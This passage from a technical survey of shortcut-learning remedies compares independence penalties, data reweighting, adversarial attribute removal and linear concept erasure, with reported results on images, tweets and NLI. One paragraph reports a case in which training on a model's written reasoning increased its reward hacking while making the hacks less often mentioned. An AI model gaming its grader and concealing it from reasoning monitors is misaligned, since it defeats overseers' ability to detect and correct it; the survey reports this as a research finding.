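Reimers and colleagues present the four existing methods as unconditional, but one, from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, also gives its adversary the label. It scored 74.7% and 75.0%, so conditioning on the label wasn't enough by itself. Changing only the independence condition gives a cleaner comparison. With shape as the label, switching from unconditional to conditional HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, raised accuracy from 74.4% to 84.6%. The same switch for mutual information raised it from 58.3% to 84.0%.

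### When cue and label always coincide

These gains are puzzling because the conditional penalty should be zero here. If every cross is green, the label reveals the colour, so *H*(*A*|*Y*) is zero and the penalty is zero for every representation. In the bird data *H*(*A*|*Y*) is 0.29 bits, and with 99% agreement it would be 0.08 bits. The maximum dependence that the penalty can detect therefore shrinks as the shortcut gets stronger. Makar and D'Amour assume that the label and the cue do not coincide completely, because a model's behaviour on combinations that never occur in training cannot be learned from the data.

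The preprint version, *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021), contains a likely explanation. The attribute in the shape task was the image's mean colour, measured after adding noise to every pixel, so it varied slightly among the green crosses. If the noise is independent across the 64 pixels, the mean hue has a standard deviation of about 0.007 within a class, while the classes differ by 0.6. A penalty on these small variations can discourage features that respond smoothly to colour, but not a feature that only distinguishes green from violet.

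Tuning probably helped as well. Reimers and colleagues chose settings on an unbiased validation set and note that the settings influence whether a network learns shape or colour. A network that used only colour would score 50% in the shape task, so the 81.9% from ordinary training already reflects settings that favour shape. They also checked whether the trained classifiers were conditionally independent of the attribute. In the shape task, none of the 300 runs with conditional penalties passed any of three statistical tests. In the colour task, nearly all of them passed, but so did nearly all the runs with ordinary training. The conditional penalties improved accuracy in both tasks, but it's hard to attribute the improvement to conditional independence.

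Their experiment with photographs of cats and dogs is closer to ordinary use. They varied the share of dogs with dark fur in training, gave the same share of cats light fur, and measured accuracy on an unbiased test set, averaging three runs:

| Dark-furred dogs in training | Ordinary | Unconditional HSIC | Conditional HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
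| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

Fur colour is a yes-or-no attribute here, and where it coincides completely with the label (0% and 100%), the conditional penalty makes almost no difference, as expected from the theory. Going from complete coincidence to 10% conflicting examples adds about 15 to 19 points, far more than any choice of penalty. Across the eight settings with a partial correlation, conditional HSIC beat unconditional HSIC by 2.6 points on average, but ordinary training by only 0.9. Most of its advantage over unconditional HSIC therefore arises because the unconditional penalty does worse than ordinary training.

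### How the data arose decides which condition fits

Conditional independence isn't always the right choice. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from the requirement that changing only the cue in an input should not change the prediction. Checking this directly requires both versions of each input. But the requirement has consequences that can be measured in ordinary data, and these depend on the data's causal structure.

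| How label and cue are related | Example | Consequence for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The label and the cue both influence the input | Predicting a film review's star rating from its text, with genre as the cue | Independent of the cue given the label |
| The input influences the label, and a hidden common cause links label and cue | Predicting whether readers find a product review helpful, with its sentiment as the cue | Independent of the cue |
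| The input influences the label, and the selection of examples links label and cue | The same task, after someone has discarded negative reviews that nobody found helpful | Independent of the cue given the label |

The bird photographs belong to the anti-causal case, in which the label influences the input. In the helpfulness task, the input influences the label, since readers vote after reading the text. Suppose people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers vote "helpful" more readily. Product type then links sentiment to helpfulness. A predictor that uses only writing quality is independent of sentiment if quality is unrelated to product type, but it is not independent of sentiment given the label. If a badly written review received many helpful votes, it was probably a book review, and so probably positive. A conditional penalty would penalise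 this predictor for a dependence that the conditioning creates.

The selection case also assumes that the parts of the text affected by sentiment add no information about helpfulness once the sentiment and the rest of the text are known. Some problems don't fit this scheme. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work while ignoring pregnancy. Sex influences absence in both training and deployment, so the correlation won't disappear and their model doesn't apply.

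Veitch and colleagues tested the theory with MMD penalties on BERT, a standard language model. In one experiment they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the spelling carried information about the rating. Switching the spelling afterwards changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of reviews for the best model with a conditional penalty. The lowest rate with a marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy on the original data.

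The next experiment used unaltered reviews, with sentiment as the cue. In the anti-causal task the model predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and in the other task it predicted helpfulness. As the correlation between sentiment and the label changed, conditional penalties kept accuracy more stable in the tagging task, and marginal penalties kept it more stable in the helpfulness task. Using a marginal penalty in the tagging task made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, so choosing the wrong condition can increase a model's reliance on the cue.

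Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for the original requirement. A bird classifier could get 90% of waterbirds right over water and 90% right over land, but misclassify different birds in each case. Its output would be independent of the background given the bird type, but swapping the background would still change some predictions.

### Reweighting the data before penalising

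Another solution is to remove the correlation from the training data, so that marginal independence no longer conflicts with accuracy. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give each example the weight

*u*(*y*,*v*) = P(*y*)P(*v*) / P(*y*,*v*),

where *y* is its label and *v* its attribute. In the bird data an aligned photograph gets 0.25/0.475 = 0.53 and a conflicting one gets 0.25/0.025 = 10. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250. Bird type and background are unrelated in the weighted data, so a perfect classifier's answers no longer reveal the background. Makar and colleagues apply the weights to both the task loss and a marginal MMD penalty on the representation.

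They prove that skipping the weights causes the problem described above. In correlated data, the best predictor that ignores the cue has a non-zero MMD, so a sufficiently strict penalty excludes it. Weighting alone should remove the shortcut given unlimited data, but it makes training noisy when a few examples carry most of the weight. The 1,000 weighted bird photographs are equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*u*)²/Σ*u*². The penalty is meant to reduce this noise by ruling out models that vary with the background.

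Their medical experiment used chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the attribute. Sex correctly predicted the diagnosis in 90% of training cases. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random pneumonia case higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training method | Matched test | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
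| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty, no weights in training | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty, no weights in training | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best on the balanced test and lost almost nothing on the matched one. The comparison with ordinary training is less trustworthy. Ordinary training should do well on matched data, where the shortcut works, but it scored far below weighting alone. Its standard errors over five runs were also above 0.06.

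The conditional penalty fits the causal structure here, so something else must explain its weak results. Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches are the cause, because the penalty must compare the two attribute groups separately within each label. When 10% of cases are positive, a batch of 16 has only about two positives to compare. A batch of 32 bird photographs would average less than one waterbird on land. In their bird experiments, the conditional penalty did much worse than the weighted one at a batch size of 16.

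They also partly solve the problem of choosing the penalty's strength. They first discard every model whose weighted MMD on validation data differs significantly from zero, then pick the most accurate of the rest. This needs no data from the new conditions, and in the bird experiments it worked better than selecting on performance alone.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, developed a related method called Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD). It also begins by breaking the correlation between label and cue, either with weights or with a generative model that produces new examples. It then penalizes dependence between the cue and the representation and label taken together. Requiring only the representation to be independent of the cue would not be enough, even in balanced data. A classifier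 that was always right over water and always wrong over land would meet that requirement, because it would answer "waterbird" half the time on each background. Joint independence rules out this classifier. In balanced data, joint independence is equivalent to independence given the label, so NuRD's penalty enforces independence given the label on the reweighted data.

NuRD can also use a cue without hand labels. For the bird and X-ray tasks, Puli and colleagues used the image's border pixels as the attribute. In both tasks, the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. Because these two mixes mirror each other, the average of the matched and inverted scores estimates accuracy on a balanced test.

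| Task | Method | Matched | Inverted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| | NuRD | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Birds | Ordinary | 91% | 66% | 78.5% |
| | NuRD | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Chest X-rays from two sources | Ordinary | 89% | 37% | 63% |
| | NuRD | 75% | 61% | 68% |

The NuRD figures are for the version with weights. On the digits it reached the best accuracy possible without colour, which was 75% because the digit predicted the label only that often. Its matched and inverted scores on birds were nearly equal, which suggests that the model mostly ignores the background rather than using it in reverse. The X-ray result is less impressive than the 24-point gain on the inverted test suggests, because the matched score fell by 14 points and the average rose by only five. Later work on medical images, including Müller and Berens's benchmark, has also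 combined rebalancing with penalties.

### Remaining disagreements and recent alternatives

Puli and colleagues object that conditional independence can be too strict even when the label influences the input. Suppose glare from water makes a bird's bill harder to see. A good classifier should then give the bill less weight over water, so its output should depend on the background even among birds of the same type. Makar and D'Amour acknowledge a similar case in heart traces, where the same condition looks different in a child and an adult. NuRD's theory allows a classifier to use the cue this way, but the penalty NuRD applies in practice does not.

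*DISCO* (2025) responds to the objection by penalising only the final prediction, using a conditional form of distance correlation. The internal layers can still use the cue as long as the output is independent of it given the label. This helps if a layer needs the cue to cancel its effect on other features, but not in the glare example, where the output should depend on the background. *DISCO* includes a proof that the condition is sufficient to block particular causal paths from the cue to the prediction. Veitch and colleagues found that the condition isn't sufficient, but they required every individual prediction to stay the same, so the two results seem compatible.

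Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence Calibration as Shortcut Mitigation*, correct a model's predictions without changing its representation. They argue that ordinary training calibrates a model to the share of positive cases in each cue group, which causes errors when those shares change. In the bird data, a water background alone implies odds of 19 to 1 for a waterbird. If the bird's own features favour a landbird by 3 to 1, a calibrated model still gives odds of about 6 to 1 for a waterbird. Dividing those odds by 19 gives 3 to 1 for a landbird, which is correct when the background is uninformative. Kina and Petersen similarly recalibrated an ordinarily trained medical image classifier, and its AUROC on the group where the shortcut misleads rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The representation evidently already contained the useful features, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues' earlier success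 in retraining only the final layer.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) proposes editing the input instead. In one example, the task is to predict a person's occupation from a biography, and the cue is gender. A second language model rewrites the names and pronouns to express a chosen gender and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. These edits supply the second version of each input that Veitch and colleagues lacked, which reduces the need for a condition on whole distributions. The method depends on how cleanly the editor can separate the cue from the content, which is probably easier for pronouns than for an image's background or a hospital's scanner.

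## Why the cue can remain after the adversary has been defeated

An adversary's accuracy can fall to chance while the representation still contains the attribute. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed this with tweets. Its classifiers predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg inferred sentiment from the emojis in each tweet, then deleted the emojis. The attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels were automatic estimates based partly on the words in the tweets, so race was unusually easy to predict from the text. Labels and attributes were balanced and unrelated to each other, so chance accuracy was always 50%.

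The encoder was a small recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word, and the adversary was a network with one hidden layer. After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe on its representations, using the adversary's architecture and the same training tweets. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. The probe reached 56.0% on the same 10,000 development tweets, where chance variation is about half a percentage point. On tweets not used in adversarial training, the probe's accuracy was 59.7%.

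| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every row. Adversarial training removed some information, but very little about gender. For a balanced attribute, a probe accuracy of 64.5% implies that the representation contains at least 0.06 bits about race, and 56.0% implies at least 0.01 bits.

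Elazar and Goldberg tested one explanation for the gap, that the encoder had hidden the attribute only in the tweets it was trained on. They trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the encoder had not fully hidden the attribute in the training tweets either. Rare words may explain part of the leakage. Tweets for which the probes consistently predicted the writer's race contained rarer words than the others, and the encoder may have had too few examples of such words to learn to neutralise them.

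The more general explanation is probably that the adversary had not kept up with the encoder's changes, as in the earlier example of the swapped signs. A fresh probe can still find the cue because it trains on a fixed representation. Resetting the adversary's weights at intervals did not help, nor did giving it a head start in training, but neither method lets the adversary catch up before every encoder step.

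### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg also tried wider adversaries, larger values of λ, and ensembles of adversaries with different random starting weights. The figures below are fresh-probe accuracies, so lower is better.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard: 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
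| 500 hidden units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| 8,000 hidden units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Giving the adversary more capacity doesn't reliably help. The widest adversary reduced leakage of gender but left age slightly easier to recover than with no adversary. Using five adversaries helped in all three settings but lowered task accuracy by three to five points relative to ordinary training. With ten adversaries, the main task couldn't be trained, and with λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never rose above chance.

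They then made race correlate with sentiment, and trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets so that it could not score well by predicting sentiment. Probe accuracy was 73.5% after ordinary training and 60.6% with the standard adversary. Wider adversaries were less effective, leaving it at 63.8% to 69.4%, while an ensemble of five standard ones lowered it to 58.6%. Task accuracy fell from 79.5% with ordinary training to 71.5% with the ensemble. Some of that loss may be desirable, since the cue presumably contributed to the 79.5%, but a balanced test would be needed to know how much.

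Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that developers should check it with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data. The check takes little extra work because it uses only the frozen representations and the attribute labels that adversarial training already requires.

### Why a probe for the cue also uses the task features

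A newly trained probe solves the problem of an out-of-date adversary, but its accuracy doesn't show which features it uses. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for an attribute can give weight to task features even when the attribute's own features identify it perfectly.

The bird photographs can be plotted with a background feature on the horizontal axis, positive for water and negative for land, and a bird feature on the vertical axis, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds. A vertical line through the centre separates the backgrounds without error, and a probe with this boundary ignores the bird. If the photographs closest to the line are aligned ones, at the upper right and lower left, leaning the top of the line to the left moves it away from both. It also moves the line closer to the conflicting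 photographs at the upper left and lower right, but these are far enough away to allow this.

Max-margin training maximizes the distance between the line and the closest example, so it produces the leaning line. The next table shows the calculation for three waterbird photographs. The landbird photographs have the same values with both signs reversed.

| Photograph | Bird feature | Background feature | Distance from vertical line | Distance from best line |
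|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, indistinct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Waterbird on water, distinct | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.53 |
| Waterbird on land | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1.26 |

The best line gives the background feature a weight of 0.95 and the bird feature a weight of 0.32. Using the bird feature raises the smallest distance from 1 to 1.26 but doesn't improve accuracy, because both lines classify every background correctly.

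For the general case, let *z*ₚ be the background feature and *z*ₘ the bird feature, and tilt the boundary by an angle θ. The probe's score becomes

cos θ · *z*ₚ + sin θ · *z*ₘ.

The squared weights still add up to one, so the size of the score is still the distance from the boundary. Take a photograph at the smallest distance *d*, and let *e* be the size of its bird feature, counted as positive when the bird agrees with the background. Its new distance is *d* cos θ + *e* sin θ, which for a small angle is approximately

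*d* + *e*θ − *d*θ²/2.

The gain is proportional to θ and the loss to θ², so a small enough tilt always helps when *e* is positive. All the other photographs start further away than *d*, so a small enough tilt can't bring them closer than *d*. Kumar and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 extends this argument to any number of features.

The lemma requires that some weighted sum of task features separate the two attribute values, but only among the closest examples. When the attribute has a single feature, this condition is also necessary. It seems likely to hold in data like the bird photographs, because aligned photographs outnumber conflicting ones by 19 to 1, so most of the photographs with the most ambiguous backgrounds will be aligned.

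### How an encoder can keep the cue and still satisfy the adversary

The same argument applies when the two features are swapped. A max-margin bird classifier will give some weight to the background even when the bird feature is sufficient, much as in Puli and colleagues' earlier example with 300 numbers. Theorem 3.3 shows that an adversary may fail to prevent this.

Kumar and colleagues place a trainable linear layer between the fixed features and the two classifiers. A linear task classifier uses only one weighted sum of that layer's outputs, so they reduce the representation to a single number, ζ. The task classifier predicts the bird type from the sign of ζ, and the adversary predicts the background from the sign of βζ, where β is its weight. Now compare two encoders:

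- Clean encoder: ζ = bird feature.
- Cue-keeping encoder: ζ = 0.95 × bird feature + 0.32 × background feature.

In the example, ζ is positive for every waterbird and negative for every landbird with both encoders, so the adversary makes the same predictions with each. If 95% of the photographs are aligned, its accuracy is 95% either way, because the bird type alone predicts the background that often. But the smallest task distance is 1 with the clean encoder and 1.26 with the one that keeps the cue, so max-margin training selects the encoder that keeps the cue. With that encoder, the score depends on the background. A waterbird with a bird feature of 2 gets ζ = 2.53 on water and 1.26 on land.

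An adversary can be equally accurate on two encoders but have different losses, and the encoder trains against the loss. The theorem's second part therefore considers an encoder that maximizes the task classifier's margin minus the adversary's. In the example, a small tilt θ raises the task margin by about θ. It also raises the adversary's margin by about 2βθ, because the adversary's worst errors are on conflicting photographs. The cue-keeping encoder therefore scores higher on this objective if β is below one half. In general, Kumar and colleagues must assume that the cue helps the task classifier on its hardest examples more than it helps the adversary on the adversary's hardest examples. They also assume that label and attribute agree on the task classifier's hardest examples. The result about loss is therefore narrower than the result about accuracy.

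Both results assume a simplified model in which the original features are frozen and already disentangled, with the cue and the task information in separate dimensions. Every trainable part is linear, each set of features separates its own labels perfectly, and the loss is max-margin. Ordinary training only gradually approaches the max-margin solution. A real adversary can also be non-linear, read the whole representation, and use the size of ζ as well as its sign. The theorem proves that the objective can favour keeping the cue. This refutes any guarantee based on the adversary's accuracy, but it doesn't establish how often the cue is kept in practice.

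### Tests on text

Kumar and colleagues therefore tested networks without these restrictions. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

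For the three real datasets, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They also varied how often the attribute agreed with the label, from 50% (no relation) upwards.

Their main measure, the spuriousness score, compares a classifier with a clean one that doesn't use the cue:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy on conflicting examples) / (clean classifier's accuracy on conflicting examples)|.

A score of zero means that the two classifiers do equally well. If the clean classifier gets 90% of the conflicting photographs right, the imaginary bird classifier that got 60% right has a score of 1 − 60/90 = 0.33, and the background-only classifier has a score of 1. Because of the absolute value, a classifier that uses the cue backwards and gets every conflicting photograph right also has a positive score, here 0.11. The clean classifier has to be estimated, which Kumar and colleagues did by training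 on examples with only one attribute value. On the synthetic text, they also changed a sentence's length directly and measured how much the prediction changed. This measure correlated with the spuriousness score at 0.83.

The score reflects the purpose of adversarial training better than a probe's accuracy does, because it measures performance where the cue misleads. By this measure, adversarial training achieved little, even though Kumar and colleagues chose the adversarial strength that removed the attribute most effectively. On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave a lower score than ordinary training at every level of correlation, but the score stayed well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on the two Twitter datasets or the synthetic text. On the synthetic text, ordinary training had a score of zero and adversarial training raised it.

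On MultiNLI, a probe's accuracy after adversarial training ended near the rate at which the label and the attribute agreed. Successful removal would give the same accuracy, as in the example with the two encoders, so only the spuriousness score showed that the model still relied on negation words.

In another MultiNLI experiment, Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial training to a clean classifier. Its spuriousness score was low for the first six iterations and rose from the seventh onwards, at every level of correlation. They propose this as a basic test for any removal method, which shouldn't make a classifier start using the cue if it didn't already. The adversary may not be solely responsible for the rise, because where the training data were correlated, the task loss could also have taught the classifier to use negation words.

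### Leakage and use

Elazar and Goldberg count any attribute information that a fresh probe can recover as a failure of adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues object that a feature can be present in the representation without affecting the model's predictions, as in the networks of Qiu and colleagues, which kept the cue but gave it little weight.

The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Elazar and Goldberg wanted representations from which nobody could recover an author's race, so they were right to measure leakage. Leakage also matters when someone will train a new classifier on the representation. But it affects a finished classifier's accuracy on new data only if the classifier uses the leaked information. In their balanced experiments, race was unrelated to the label, so race by itself would have done little to help the classifier predict the label. They also recovered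 race with 84.7% accuracy from DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, but this figure alone doesn't show how much DeepMoji's emoji predictions depend on race.

Kim and colleagues argued earlier that a model can't use a cue missing from its representation. That still holds, but we can't conclude from one failed probe that the cue is missing.

A probe trained on correlated data can also get its accuracy from the task features. Elazar and Goldberg avoided the most obvious form of this error by balancing the probe's data. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trains a separate balanced probe within each task class. In the bird data, one probe would compare waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, so knowing the bird type wouldn't help.

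Removing the cue to test whether a model uses it can also mislead. In amnesic probing, researchers remove an attribute from a trained model's representation and treat a fall in task accuracy as evidence that the model used it. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy also fell for classifiers that didn't use the attribute, because the removal damaged task features. Editing the cue in the input avoids this problem when it's possible to change the cue without changing anything else.

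Training can also suppress a visible sign of a behaviour without suppressing the behaviour itself. For example, in its safety card for the Gemini 4 Argon language model, Google describes a small run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking (gaming the grader) in the model's solutions rose by 26% while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

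### Erasing the cue with linear algebra

Since a trained adversary offers no guarantee, some researchers remove the attribute from a finished representation with a linear operation instead. The best-known early method is iterative null-space projection (INLP). As *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes it, INLP trains a linear probe for the attribute, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. If *w* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, each step replaces *z* with

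*z* − (*w*·*z*)*w*.

This works well if *w* points along the cue, but Lemma 3.1 gives a reason why it may not. In the example with three waterbird photographs, the best probe has weights of 0.32 on the bird feature and 0.95 on the background. After the projection, the number in the bird position is

0.9 × bird feature − 0.3 × background feature.

A task classifier that used only the bird position before this step now depends on the background too. A hard-to-recognise waterbird with a bird feature of 0.5, over obvious water with a background feature of 2, scores 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15 and is classified as a landbird. All the original photographs are still classified correctly, so training accuracy doesn't drop. The projection has also reduced two dimensions to one. The remaining dimension separates the bird types, so it also predicts the background on every aligned photograph, and a second step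 would remove it and leave nothing.

Kumar and colleagues proved general versions of both effects and observed them on text. They applied INLP to the representations of clean classifiers, which they kept frozen. On synthetic text, task accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI it fell to chance except where there was no correlation, and on the Twitter datasets it generally fell below 60%. Stopping early, as developers of INLP recommend, didn't avoid the problem. With 80% agreement between sentence length and label, changing the length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the iteration where task accuracy first dropped, which was more than in the original classifier.

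Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) guarantees that no linear predictor of the attribute can achieve a lower convex loss, such as cross-entropy, than the best constant prediction. This property is called linear guardedness, and LEACE achieves it while changing the representation as little as possible. For a yes-or-no attribute, linear guardedness means that both groups have the same average representation.

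This can still be the wrong goal when cue and label are correlated. Suppose the bird and background features are both exactly +1 or −1, with the usual 95% agreement. The only linear combination with the same average for both backgrounds is the bird feature minus 0.9 times the background feature, or a multiple of it:

| Photograph | Share of training data | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 0.1 |
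| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | −1.9 |
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | −0.1 |

The average is zero over water and zero over land, as the guarantee requires. The sign still gives the bird type and so predicts the background with 95% accuracy, which doesn't contradict the guarantee because accuracy isn't a convex loss. A non-linear probe can identify the background exactly from the four values. The values are also badly suited to classifying birds. If each original feature also had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bird feature alone would classify 98% of photographs correctly, but the sign of what remains after erasure would classify nearly every conflicting photograph correctly and only about 56% of aligned ones. This is the same overcorrection as under marginal independence. Fitting LEACE on rebalanced data would avoid it here, because the two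 features would be uncorrelated and the erasure would remove only the background.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces SPLINCE, a method that keeps linear guardedness and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a yes-or-no attribute, SPLINCE and LEACE give identical predictions once someone retrains an unregularised linear classifier on the erased representation. In the bird example, that classifier would have only the four values in the table to work with, up to a change of scale. Preserving the covariance can help if the classifier stays frozen or its retraining includes a penalty on large weights.

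All these guarantees apply only to linear classifiers and to the data used to fit the eraser. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimation error can let even a linear probe beat chance on new data. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) adds that a non-linear adversary can still retrieve a linearly erased attribute, and that methods aimed at all classifiers often lose much other information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also proves that when label and attribute are correlated, even a representation that is fully independent of the attribute must reveal something about it once the task label is known, if the representation is still informative about the task.

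None of the guarantees covers task accuracy, either on familiar data or on data where the cue has changed, so accuracy has to be measured separately. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports both worst-group accuracy and leakage. A non-linear eraser called KRaM had lower non-linear leakage on several of the paper's datasets, but its worst-group accuracy was often lower too.

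## Adversaries that see half the input: text inference and visual questions

The adversaries and erasers discussed so far all need labels for the cue. Many text datasets lack them because the cue is a loose collection of words and habits of phrasing. Some tasks avoid this problem because their input has two halves, and neither half should be enough to determine the answer. The adversary receives one half and tries to predict the task's answer rather than a cue label. If it succeeds, that half probably contains a cue.

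In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces the cues in the SNLI dataset to the way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradicting hypothesis is that she is not taking money for them, and the neutral one is that she sells them to help provide for her family. Many hypotheses follow the same pattern, so negation became a sign of contradiction, and a stated purpose became a sign of neutrality.

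Cues in the hypothesis strongly predict the label. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small language model scored 89.4% on SNLI with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, where guessing gives 33.3%. Ordinary models that see both sentences also rely on these cues. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that InferSent, the network in most of the NLI experiments below, scored above 95% on examples where the hypothesis cue agrees with the label and below 60% where it points to the wrong label.

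In visual question answering, the two halves of the input are the picture and the question. Grand and Belinkov cite an early dataset in which the answer to "What sport is…?" was "tennis" 41% of the time, and the answer to "Do you see a…?" was "yes" 87% of the time.

### What the adversary penalises

An NLI model of this kind encodes the two sentences separately. The task classifier receives both vectors, while the adversary receives only the hypothesis vector, *h*. The encoder's objective is still *T* − λ*V*, but *V* is now the adversary's loss on the label, and the reversed gradient reaches only the hypothesis encoder. With a perfect adversary, the penalty is λ times *I*(*h*;*Y*), the information *h* carries about the label.

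Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derive this objective from a harder task, which is to predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. Spotting the word "not" in the hypothesis doesn't help with that. By Bayes' rule,

log P(premise | label, hypothesis) = log P(label | premise, hypothesis) − log P(label | hypothesis) + log P(premise | hypothesis).

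They treat the last term as a constant. Ordinary training already raises the first term on the right-hand side. The new part is to lower the probability that a hypothesis-only classifier assigns to the correct label, and reversing an adversary's gradient does this.

Their other method, premise swapping, needs no second classifier. It pairs some hypotheses with premises from other examples and reverses the gradient into the hypothesis encoder, so that the model gets worse at predicting the original label without the right premise. Its justification is weaker because it replaces the logarithm of an average over premises with an average of logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the result is an upper bound on the quantity that training should raise, so raising the bound does not guarantee that the quantity itself rises. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round.) A neutral hypothesis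 also often stays neutral when the premise changes, in which case the method penalises a correct answer.

Belinkov and colleagues first tried both methods on strings of letters. The hypothesis follows from the premise if their first letters match, and in the training data every entailed hypothesis also ends in *c*. An ordinary model learned to look for the *c* and scored 50% on test pairs without it. With strong enough settings, the adversary raised this to 100%. The example suits the method because the first letter of the hypothesis reveals nothing about the label on its own, so the encoder can drop the *c* without losing anything it needs.

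In real sentences, the same word can be both a shortcut cue and content the task needs. One SNLI premise describes a dog running through the woods, and its hypothesis describes the dog as sleeping. Hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions 88% of the time, so a vector that records the word helps the adversary predict the label. But the task classifier also needs the word to tell that the sentences conflict. The adversary can't be given the label, as in conditional independence, because the label is what it has to predict. Rebalancing the data would work in principle, since "sleeping" wouldn't help the adversary if it were equally common with all three labels.

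Visual questions have a worse version of this problem, because a question legitimately narrows down its answers. Suppose half the questions in a dataset have the answer "yes" or "no", half have the answer "red" or "blue", and all four answers are equally common. The answer then has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the kind of question removes one of them. The penalty also discourages the question vector from carrying that bit. If the vector were fully independent of the answer, it couldn't reveal that the question asks for a colour. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, expected strong penalties to have this effect. They add that "blue" is a reasonable first guess for the colour of the sky, as long as the picture can change it.

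### Results on text inference

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained InferSent on SNLI with each method. They tested it on the full test set and on SNLI-hard, the subset that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| Hypothesis adversary | 83.6% | 66.3% |
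| Premise swapping | 78.3% | 55.6% |

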